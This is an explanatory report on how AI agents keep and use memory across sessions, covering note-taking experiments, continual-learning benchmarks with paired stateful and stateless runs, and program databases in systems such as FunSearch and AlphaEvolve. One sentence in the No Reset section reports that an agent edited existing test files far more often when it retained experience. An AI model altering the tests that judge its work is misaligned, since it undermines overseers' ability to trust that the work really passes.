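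Each note gets one line in the index, and the agent decides from that line whether to open the file. In some systems, software picks the notes before the model starts work. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries before receiving each task. It selected the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available. Loading a note automatically avoids this problem, but the note takes up room in every session, and a false note can mislead the agent in all of them.

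An agent can correct a note whenever it notices a mistake. Some companies have added an offline review, often called dreaming. Between sessions, the model compares its notes with the transcripts, fixes errors, merges duplicates and moves details out of the index. AI Learning, a site with unofficial notes on an Anthropic workshop, describes a version that writes its results to a new store and leaves the old one untouched, so a person can compare the two before accepting the changes.

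### Learning what to write down

Anthropic used a database task from *Continual Learning Bench* to test how well its models take notes. The model answers a series of questions by querying a database, sees the correct answer after each one, and can then write notes for later questions. Every question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over.

According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to test its guesses and turn the results into rules, and most of its entries explained how it had verified the rule. Park reports that Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 on average with notes and 0.655 without them.

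Older models needed more guidance. Sonnet 4.6 often didn't read its notes, and its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when the researchers told it to read them before answering and to test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told to. A stricter instruction, to record only failures, erased most of what Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 had gained from having notes. In a research group, the same rule would leave out the reason for the batch size, though the group might be tempted to adopt it because failed attempts so often go unrecorded.

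Note-taking is easier in this task than in research because the agent learns the right answer after every question. A researcher gets a score from each training run, but nobody tells her whether a half-point improvement was real.

In another experiment, which had no answer key, models played *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which badges mark progress, with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and earned one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had written 10 files and earned four. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) reports that the folders held about 978,000 and 43,400 characters, respectively. At 3.5 characters per token, that is roughly 280,000 and 12,000 tokens.

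Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met. The state of the game kept changing, so these files kept going out of date, and the model spent more and more time on them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down only what the game would not show it again, such as plans, routes and rules it had worked out. But Fable 5 is also a generally far stronger model, so how much its notes contributed can't be judged from the badges. Giving each model the other's notes would help to separate the effect of the notes from that of general ability.

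Even a model that takes good notes can record a rule that the evidence barely supports. Fable 5 failed seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch in Pokémon, then changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. Catching is partly random, so one success is weak evidence that timing matters. A research agent could similarly turn a lucky training run into a rule, and in later sessions it would read the rule with no sign that luck produced the result.

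### Linking the notes together

Separate notes can be hard to search, so Anthropic also had Claude build a wiki of linked pages. Claude worked from about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 wrote pages, corrected them against the files and merged duplicates. The researchers then graded Claude's answers to 25 questions about the files.

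| What Claude could use | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did slightly worse than ordinary search. Using the wiki and search together gave the best answers and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each session of building the wiki had used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions to save that many tokens. The better answers are therefore a stronger reason to build one, although an eight-point gain on 25 questions is a fairly small result.

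The wiki helped more when an answer was spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed several documents, Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki did not clearly help. In a third case, the wiki grew to 1.77 times the size of the documents it was meant to condense.

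Comparing the researcher's February and April scores also requires combining facts from several places. Once the connection has been made in one session, a wiki page on the test could record it for all later sessions.

### A false note and its correction

The *Pokémon* runs also included a note that did harm. To progress, the player has to cross Mt. Moon from west to east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road leading to the mountain. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it therefore believed it had already crossed and recorded Mt. Moon as done. It soon fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had just walked too far west.

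The researchers continued the game in two ways. In one, Claude kept the false note, fell back three times and never reached the next city. In the other, they first ran an offline review, which compared the notes with the record of the session, found the error and rewrote the note. Claude then walked straight back to the mountain and crossed it.

This is only one case, but it shows how a false note can persist. Claude explained each new failure in a way that fitted the note. The review worked because the record contained evidence against it. Offline review could correct a note in the researcher's project that misstated a score, since the logs would contain the real one. It would be less likely to correct a note claiming that one ordering was better than another if the claim rested on a single lucky run that nobody had repeated.

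### When the facts change

Notes can also start out true and become false. In *The State of Agent Memory*, a newsletter issue sponsored by a company that sells memory software, Bronsdon (2026) describes an agent that insisted an approval was still pending a week after he had cleared it. He thinks most products save and recall notes well enough, and that the hard part is correcting the notes.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from outdated notes in a simulation. A simple program had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and partway through, the tool that used to work stopped working. Notes helped before the change, but afterwards a program that only ever added notes succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for a program with no memory. Keeping only the most recent success didn't help, because the program kept following the old note and failing, so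 it had no new success to record.

The reason is simple to state. Let ξ be the chance that the system retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the amount by which notes that are still true raise the success rate. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

If an outdated note appears in half of all tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time, the other notes have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to compensate.

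The method that Zhou and colleagues propose counts how often later evidence has supported a note (s) and contradicted it (f). It estimates the chance that the note still holds as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

and retires the note when q falls below 0.3, though it keeps a copy for later checking. A note with ten confirmations would survive 24 contradictions under this rule alone, so the method also retires notes that have mostly failed in recent tasks. With both rules, the program succeeded 95% of the time after the reversal.

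The 21% and 31% come from a fixed program that followed the notes, so they are not estimates for real agents. A language model might stop following a note that had failed twice. In a separate test with a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, accuracy on facts that had changed was 58% when the system kept every note and 89% when it retired outdated ones. That test had no run without memory, so it can't show whether keeping the old notes was worse than having no notes at all.

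The method also needs to recognize when two notes conflict, which is easy if one gives the batch limit as 256 and another gives it as 512. But a February score and a note about the March change to the test are both true, and the mistake is to compare the February score with a score from after the change. The method's accuracy was 4% on questions that required the model to combine several facts.

### Searching the whole record

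An agent could keep everything and decide what is relevant once it has a question. Kumar (2026) argues for this approach in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, saying that every summary throws away information a future task might need. He claims that an agent searching its own event log matches or beats specialized memory systems on all major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing for strong models. Kumar was writing for Hatchery, a vendor in this field, so these claims are partly marketing.

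Another vendor reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports that searching old transcripts gave coding agents "zero performance benefit" and may have made them worse. His report is somewhat more credible because his company had built a product around such searches, but he publishes no measurements and now sells other agent tools. He thinks the detailed explanations his team's agents write for every code change already contain the useful parts of each transcript.

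Both reports could be right. Memory benchmarks often test recall of events recorded only in the log, whereas theahura's agents had good documents to read. The researcher's project is closer to the benchmarks because it has no note on the old scores and no logs of seven failed orderings. Transcripts would help, but only if an agent had been present when those things happened.

His team also has agents review the company's work each week and propose updates to the agents' shared instructions. People accept fewer than 20% of the proposals. theahura infers that the rest would have made the agents worse, but some may have been harmless or redundant. In thousands of sessions, he never saw an agent remove outdated context, which he attributes to models treating whatever is in their context window as true. The corrected Mt. Moon note shows that a model can correct mistakes in its notes when its task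 is to check them.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that clearing old tool output from the context window improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and that also giving the model a memory folder raised the improvement to 39%. These figures suggest a modest gain from notes, about 8% over clearing alone.

### Guessing what will matter

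Lorica calls every note a prediction that something will matter later. When the test questions changed in March, the researcher had no new scores to compare with the old ones, so she had little reason to write anything down. A complete transcript makes this prediction less important, but only if the agent thinks to search it.

Taking notes is much easier when you know which question they will be used to answer. In one of Anthropic's legal tasks, a wiki built from a set of contracts at first contained 41 of the 57 facts that a brief needed, partly because several agents had overwritten one another's entries. Claude then studied where the brief had failed and rewrote the wiki-building instructions so that each contract got its own page with its terms quoted word for word. The new wiki contained all 57 facts. Claude knew which facts mattered because it had already failed at the same task. In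 a research project, an AI may waste a month before it learns which facts it should have recorded.

The researcher's unexplained hunch about the dead end is harder to save. She could write that the idea will probably fail, but that would give the agent only her verdict and not the ability that produced it, so the agent would need to ask her again about the next idea.

An agent's own hunches may be easier to preserve. The sense of a project it develops during a session comes from its weights and the text in its context window, so the same model could form much the same impression by rereading that text. Once the record outgrows the window, a few lines of notes have to replace hundreds of results, and a judgment that depended on seeing all of them may be lost.

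The main reply is that newer models are better at choosing what to record. Sonnet 4.6 saved untested guesses, whereas Opus 5 saved rules along with the evidence for them, and Opus 5.5 finished *Pokémon Red* with a small set of notes that it revised as it played. If the trend continues, agents might record much that people leave out, such as how surprising a result was or which explanation they half believe. Writing this down takes an agent little effort, and an agent has no reputation to protect by leaving it out.

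So far, however, the improvement has mostly been in rules that an agent can state clearly and test within minutes. This doesn't show whether notes can also convey a sense of which idea deserves a month of computing. Researchers could test this by asking a fresh agent that has only the notes to predict which of the next experiments will fail, then comparing its predictions with those of an agent that still has the original results in its context window.

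## Experiments comparing agents that keep their experience with agents that are reset

A model can score well on a series of tasks without learning from any of them, as Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on testing continual learning. It may already have known how to do them. Rising scores don't prove learning either, because the later tasks may be easier.

To isolate what experience adds, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks twice. In the stateful run, the agent keeps its experience from one task to the next. In the stateless run, the researchers reset it before each task. Then they subtract:

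gain = stateful score − stateless score

Task difficulty and the model's general ability affect an agent's score both with and without its experience, so their effects largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose one agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with its experience and 78 without it, while another passes 50 and 30. The first agent is better, but experience helps it pass only 2 more tasks, compared with 20 more for the second.

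The gain from keeping experience reflects everything the agent carries over, including old code, useful facts and false notes, so it can be negative. It also depends partly on luck, because the same agent can do better or worse when it repeats a task.

### Six kinds of work with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* applies this design to six kinds of work. Each has a hidden pattern that the model can't know from training but can discover as it goes along. To compare them, the benchmark divides the gain by the most that the agent could have gained:

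normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, which means that the harness simply kept the whole conversation in the context window. The formula gives these results for its published scores:

| Work | What the agent can discover | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | Growth rates that hold across stores and years | 71% |
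| Querying a database | What the cryptic table and column names mean | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two repositories | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests | 23% |
| Studying a fictional disease | Which traits affect survival across several studies | 7% |
| Playing poker | How each opponent plays | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, which understates how much the agent learned compared with a perfect learner, because no learner could reach the maximum. To do so in the database task, an agent would have to answer even the first question without exploring. In the radio task, it would have to report certain channels starting with the first scan, even though they stay almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison.

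The disease task is the most like research. Agents receive five studies, one after another, each with its own variables and a biased sample of patients. They have to combine the evidence to estimate survival for 36 groups, without feedback on their accuracy. Most systems gained little or nothing from experience. One agent had seen data on family history and education in earlier studies, but when a later study lacked those variables, it decided that the groups defined by them didn't apply and gave the same estimate for 28 groups.

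In the sales task, where agents do see their scores, an agent that had scored 0.945 decided its forecast for a bed frame in New York was too high. It predicted flat sales for five years and scored 0.936. It then decided this forecast was too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year. A researcher who changed her theory after every half-point difference between training runs would make the same mistake.

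### Plain context against dedicated memory systems

*Continual Learning Bench* also tested systems that select or rewrite what the agent remembers. The fairest comparison is between systems that ran the same model, GPT-5.4.

| System | What it keeps | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracted memories, ten of which it retrieves at each step | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain in-context learning | The whole conversation | 20.1% | $18.40 |
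| Codex | The conversation, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | A playbook that it updates after each task | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Notes that the model writes for itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Plain in-context learning clearly beat ACE and the notepad. Mem0 matched in-context learning's gain but had a lower overall score. The notepad made Sonnet 4.6 much worse at poker. The agent won about 115 betting units over 120 hands with its notes, compared with 317 when the researchers reset it before every hand.

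These results favor keeping the full record while it fits in the context window. They provide less evidence about projects whose record is too long to fit. *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten models over 346 rounds, had more encouraging results for memory. Every memory setup beat having no memory, but adding a separate memory system to the harness's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Lessons from one type of task can also interfere with performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code in 27 randomly ordered series of tasks. Storing lessons separately for each type of task raised average performance by 0.063 compared with one shared memory, and by 0.055 compared with a memory that was never updated, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the one that was never updated.

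### Half-hour research tasks

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, applied the paired design to machine-learning research. In each task, an agent had 30 minutes to develop a model for a dataset. It could write code, run experiments and submit any number of solutions, but had to choose a final one. The researchers scored every solution on hidden test data after the run, so the agent could not tune its work to those scores.

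The agents worked on nine families of three to five related tasks. In three families, the agent had to predict different things from the same artificial dataset. In another, it had to find the formula behind noisy measurements. Three more involved forecasting electricity or traffic data, and the last two used assorted real-world tables. The first task in each family can't benefit from earlier ones, which left 32 tasks for comparing the stateful and stateless runs of each agent.

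Qin and colleagues converted all scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and measured three things:

- **First solution:** the quality of the first valid solution.
- **Final result:** the quality of the solution the agent chose at the end.
- **Search efficiency:** the quality of the best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. It counts as zero until the agent has a valid solution.

An agent that submits an 80-point solution after 10 minutes and never improves on it has a search efficiency of 80 × 20/30, or about 53. If it submits the same solution after 5 minutes, its efficiency is 67.

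| Agent | Gain in search efficiency | Time saved before first valid solution | Efficiency gain without that time saving | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | 9.2 min | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | 8.6 min | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | 3.4 min | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | 2.4 min | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | 0.8 min | +0.5 | +0.2 |

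All five agents were more efficient when they kept their experience. Each of the three smallest gains could be due to luck, since the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by up to 7.14 points when the researchers repeated its runs three times, and they ran the other agents only once. But if experience made no difference, all five agents would show gains only about one time in 32.

The advantage was mostly temporary. A quarter of the way through the half hour, the experienced agents' best solutions were 24.0 points ahead on average. The lead fell to 15.7 points at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline.

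### What the early lead consists of

Nearly all of the efficiency gain comes from having a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached a valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience than without it, and its final solutions without experience averaged 73 points. Having a 73-point solution for an extra 9.2 minutes out of 30 would add about 22 points of efficiency, and the measured gain was 21.3. The same calculation comes within two points of the measured gain for all five agents.

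Qin and colleagues' own controls are consistent with this. When they measured time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a large gain. Comparing equal numbers of solutions from each run gave a similar result. When they also subtracted the quality of the first solution, the gain became slightly negative for every agent. This control is harsh because an agent that starts with a better solution has less left to improve. Still, there is no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

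This resembles METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, in which the contractors needed roughly 80 extra minutes regardless of the job's length. If experience only removes a delay at the start, it would matter a great deal in a half-hour task but very little in a six-month project.

However, most of these tasks test whether an agent can carry methods from one small project to another. They involve few facts that, like the changed test questions, matter only within one project. The three families that reuse a dataset come closer to testing project-specific knowledge. In those families, for four of the five agents, the efficiency advantage was larger on every later task than on the first.

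Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent whose final results clearly improved, and most of that improvement came from two families, the formulas and one of the forecasting sets. Its average gain on the other seven families was about 1.2 points. It may have learned mainly how to avoid failed submissions, which fell from 31% of its attempts to 8%.

### Relevant, irrelevant and no insight cards

An agent that resumes an old session has its code and transcripts as well as any lessons it has drawn. To test the lessons alone, Qin and colleagues started a fresh session for each task in one family of forecasting tasks and passed on only "insight cards". Agents had written these after earlier experiments to record their conclusions, the evidence, their confidence and when the advice might fail. Some sessions received cards from earlier tasks in the same family, some received cards from an unrelated family, and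 some received none.

| Agent | Final result: relevant cards vs. none | Final result: unrelated cards vs. none | First solution: relevant vs. unrelated | Search efficiency: relevant vs. unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 | −2.9 | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 | +5.9 | −0.9 |

For these two agents, unrelated cards improved the final result as much as relevant ones. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing from relevant cards compared with having none. Relevant cards gave both of them better first solutions than unrelated cards did, but lowered their search efficiency by 15.5 and 27.3 points.

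Someone might have mistakenly credited the 14.7 points to what Sonnet 4.6 had learned about electricity data if the experiment had left out the run without cards or, especially, the unrelated cards. The unrelated cards may have helped because some came from other kinds of forecasting and contained general advice. The run without cards may also have been unlucky, which would make both kinds of card look good. With only four tasks per agent, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

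### When an old lesson misleads

Individual runs show how the same kind of experience can help or hurt. On one forecasting task, Sonnet 4.6 recognized the structure of the previous task and reused the code from that task, but refitted the models and dropped one that did badly on the new data. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, compared with 0.596 for the fresh agent's final solution.

In another run, Sonnet 4.6 had 21 relevant cards, which described a nearly identical dataset and recommended a particular type of model. It produced a valid solution in 9 minutes and stopped exploring, with a final error of 0.588. With 21 unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes but explored more widely and reached an error of 0.543. With no cards, its error was 0.538.

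Opus 5 overapplied a sensible lesson from its first task in one family. It had spent that task on a large experiment and run out of time before submitting anything, so it wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a small model on part of the data and submitted only two solutions. The fresh agent submitted eight, including a combination of 11 neural networks, and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the agent that kept its experience. Other programs were using the same machine, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

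Some failures had little to do with memory. GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its earlier code to a new dataset and had a good solution after 4.5 minutes. It then kept adjusting the model to fit the practice data and chose a final version with nearly twice the error of that solution. Better recall would not have prevented this, because the agent's mistake was to trust a small improvement on the practice data.

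### Up to forty tasks in one session

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) used much longer sequences. It ran the tasks from two existing tests, designed for agents that start each task fresh, one after another in a single session. One test has up to 40 real issues from the same code repository, in the order of the project's history. The agent kept its conversation and its own files, while the repository was set to the correct starting point for each issue. The other test has up to 20 errands for a personal assistant on a simulated phone.

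All three models inspected 24% to 32% fewer files per issue when they already knew the repository than when they started fresh, but this didn't lead to more solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved almost exactly as many issues as when they started fresh, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 percentage points across the tests. When it knew the repository, DeepSeek tended to make broad changes early, and it edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it started fresh.

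Reliability also fell in a way the averages don't show. GPT-5.4's average on the coding issues barely moved, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. This may be because a mistake early in a session affects several later tasks. On the simulated phone, for example, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything.

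When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that agents kept more of their history, every model's coding score fell. With the larger window, models scored lower than they did with fresh sessions, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Plain in-context learning did well in *Continual Learning Bench*, but that benchmark's tasks were designed to reward memory. The coding issues here can all be solved without it, so much of the added history was probably a distraction. Newer models that handle long contexts better may also lose less.

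### Hard assignments or a failure to learn

The best system had a pass rate of 47.7% on *Continual Learning Exam*. The exam has no stateless run for comparison, so this score doesn't show whether agents can learn on the job.

Every system took the exam under two sets of rules. Under the first, an agent could submit each assignment once. Under the second, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. Sixteen of the 17 systems did better with feedback and a second attempt, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Code rose from 42.2% to 47.7% with Opus 5 and from 27.0% to 40.2% with Sonnet 5.

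Unlike the gain in the paired design, this one combines the effects of a hint and a second attempt, both of which could help an agent that forgot everything between assignments. According to the exam's own paper, measuring retained knowledge would require a matched run in which the agent returns to its initial state before each task. The *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) protocol separates corrections within a task from the state an agent retains and from what it learns afterwards.

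The grading rules also lower scores on later assignments. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion, and the average number of criteria rises from about 19 in the first assignment to 37 in the fifth. If an agent had a 97% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass 57% of first assignments and 33% of fifth ones, even if it remembered everything. Assignments that an agent never reaches also count as failures.

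With feedback, the typical system passed 55% of second assignments when it had passed the first, and 80% of fifth assignments when it had passed the fourth. This increase might suggest learning, but few systems reached the fifth assignment in many tasks, and the tasks where they did were probably the ones that suited them best. The exam is good evidence that agents still struggle with long professional assignments, but only weak evidence about why.

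### Two readings of the small gains

The paired experiments may show that agents are bad at using experience. The agents had the earlier studies of the disease but failed to combine them, and relevant cards often helped no more than unrelated ones. If this interpretation is right, better continual learning could improve agents a great deal.

The other reading is that strong agents need less experience. In Qin and colleagues' results, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final scores among agents without experience, and keeping experience did not improve their scores. Keeping experience raised Sonnet 4.6's average from 70.3 to 77.9, close to the 79.9 that Opus 5 reached without it. Random noise in some datasets also makes a perfect score impossible, so the strongest agents may have had little room to improve.

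The two readings predict different results when an agent needs information it cannot work out for itself. If strong agents merely need less help on tasks they could do anyway, they should still gain a lot from memory in these cases. The radio task is one such case, because a fresh agent can't detect a channel that is currently silent. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 out of 90 on it with its experience and 19.8 without, which supports the second reading.

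The disease task supports the first. No single study contained the answer, so the agents had to notice that several weak pieces of available evidence belonged together. Agents therefore already seem able to carry forward plain facts that they couldn't otherwise find, but are worse at drawing general conclusions from a series of results. The researcher in the running example needs to do both, because she has to remember that the test questions changed in March and judge from eleven failed orderings whether the next idea is worth trying.

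The choice of tasks also affects which reading looks right. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) builds some series of tasks so that later tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions, and compares them with ordinary series, where such reuse is not guaranteed. A small gain on an ordinary series may only mean that there was little to reuse. Qin and colleagues cite this work to support the point that keeping experience does not always help.

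Froger and colleagues' results also suggest that agents may use experience badly because companies have trained them mostly on separate tasks. A smaller model coped better with long sessions after its developers trained it in them. If training is the cause, companies could teach agents much of this skill before release, even though they can't supply the experience itself.

### From a few hours to several months

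Coding agents typically add 220,000 tokens an hour to their context, so the five half-hour tasks in Qin and colleagues' experiment would produce about 550,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window. The experiment therefore hardly tests compaction, or whether an agent can find one note among thousands. Qin and colleagues say that studying these would require a longer series of tasks.

Short series also can't distinguish a good memory from a mediocre one. In the earlier model of handovers, an agent that keeps 90% of its lessons each time has 4.1 sessions' worth of lessons after five sessions, and one that keeps 99% has 4.9. Variation between runs could easily hide that difference, although it grows to about sevenfold over six months.

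A 30-minute limit also means that a fresh agent that repeats an old mistake loses at most half an hour. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task on one family of tasks, experience improved its final results less as the time increased, because the fresh agent could catch up. The benefit would keep shrinking over months only if a fresh agent could rediscover everything important by itself, and it could not rediscover the researcher's reason for distrusting the February scores.

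Experience might also become more harmful as it accumulates. Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do the same weather-forecasting task after two, four and six earlier tasks. Its first solution was always 3.6 to 5.5 points better than a fresh agent's, but its search efficiency was 1.8, 3.6 and 31.4 points lower, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence. *ContinualSkillBench* has longer series, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the size of the improvement varied widely by model and field.

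The most direct test would be to run the same six-month project several times with resets and several times without. The cost of the model need not rule this out. At the earlier estimate of $32 an hour for re-reading a full context window, a thousand hours of work would cost about $32,000 per run. The project's experiments would probably cost far more, because each run would need its own computing budget to repeat them from the beginning.

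## Program databases and experiment logs in automated research systems

Some automated research systems make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single problem. The model that writes each attempt retains no memory of the others, so the harness stores them with their scores and puts a selection in the context window each time. If such a record can serve the same purpose as a researcher's memory, agents may be able to finish long projects without continual learning.

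### Karpathy's autoresearch

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small example called autoresearch, which has three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second is a training script of about 630 lines that defines and trains a small language model. The third is a text file where a person writes the research strategy. The agent edits the training script, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and checks its score on data not used for training. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version. Either way, it records the result and tries something else. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who named this "the Karpathy Loop" and listed its parts as one file to modify, one metric, and a fixed time limit.

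A chart reproduced by Garry's List shows a run of 83 experiments, 15 of which the agent kept. Each kept change has a short label, such as "halve total batch 524K→262K (more steps)". The words in brackets explain the change, since smaller batches let the model fit more updates into five minutes. This label records more than the researcher in the running example did about her batch size. The 68 discarded changes appear as unlabeled gray dots.

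A low score shows that a change failed, but not why. A deeper network might be a bad idea, or it might have needed more than five minutes to train. Once the agent has restored the old code, a later session has only the score and whatever description the agent wrote.

### FunSearch's program database

Autoresearch always builds on its current best script. A program database keeps many candidates, so the search can return to an approach that looked worse at first. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used one. One task was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points in a grid with no three on a line. People supplied a program that built the set point by point, and the language model wrote only the function that decided which point to try next.

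FunSearch works as follows:

1. It picks one of several "islands", which are separate populations of programs, at random.
2. It picks two programs from that island, favoring high scores and short code.
3. It builds a prompt with the weaker program labeled version 0, the stronger one labeled version 1, and an empty version 2 for the model to write.
4. It runs the new program. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise it stores the program and its score on the same island.
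5. Every four hours, it erases the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

In the second step, FunSearch first groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. The chance of picking group i is

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's overall score and T controls how choosy the search is. When T is 1, a group that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. When T is 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely. T falls as an island fills up and periodically returns to its starting value. Together with the separate islands, this keeps variations on one fairly good program from taking over the whole database.

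FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, though only 4 of 140 runs did so. Each experiment drew on the order of a million samples from the language model. The model's weights never changed, so progress accumulated in the program database. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of context about the problem and mainly supplied varied programs, occasionally with a good idea.

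People also contributed an insight that was not in the database. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can work on whole files with hundreds of lines of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Its prompt contains a "parent" program to change and other past programs as inspiration, along with their scores. The prompt can also include program outputs, equations or research papers. Stronger models improve AlphaEvolve's results, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones, perhaps because its prompts contained so little information.

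The database combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type even if programs of another type score higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that define a type. When the database is full, it deletes some programs (*ThetaEvolve*, 2025).

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. To study what the database contributes, researchers have used ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests an open-source system of the same kind. Versions that showed the model two or three inspiration programs beat AlphaEvolve's results, but versions that showed it none did not.

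### What happens without the history

A program that is never chosen as a parent or inspiration has no effect on later attempts, even if its failure was informative. In *LabBook*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the database with a log of every attempt and a short set of notes that the agent rewrites each time. The agent can look up the code or result of any past attempt. They then removed parts of this system and tested the resulting versions on nine problems in mathematics, computer systems and scheduling, with 30 attempts per problem. A score of 1 means matching the best result that any version achieved.

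| What the model could use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, and any past attempt it looked up | 0.998 | $0.14 |
| Any past attempt it looked up, but no notes | 0.979 | $0.14 |
| Every past attempt in full | 0.949 | $0.32 |
| Notes and the best past attempt | 0.941 | $0.15 |
| Notes and the latest attempt | 0.906 | $0.15 |
| No history | 0.873 | $0.12 |

Losing access to the log did much more harm than losing the notes. Showing the model everything cost more than twice as much and worked less well than letting it choose what to see. Without any history, the model still averaged 0.873, which suggests that it could do much of this work unaided, but history made a large difference on some problems. On a vehicle-routing problem, the full system scored 0.99 and the version with no history scored 0.67.

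The log helped in a geometry problem of placing 13 points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Attempt 33 set a record that the next 43 attempts failed to beat. The agent then looked up the code from attempt 33, added two new search methods, and set a new record. Earlier in the same run, a program testing a symmetric layout had crashed because it gave nine limits for ten parameters. FunSearch would have discarded the program, but this agent noted the crash as a coding mistake rather than evidence against the layout, and the corrected version beat every earlier attempt.

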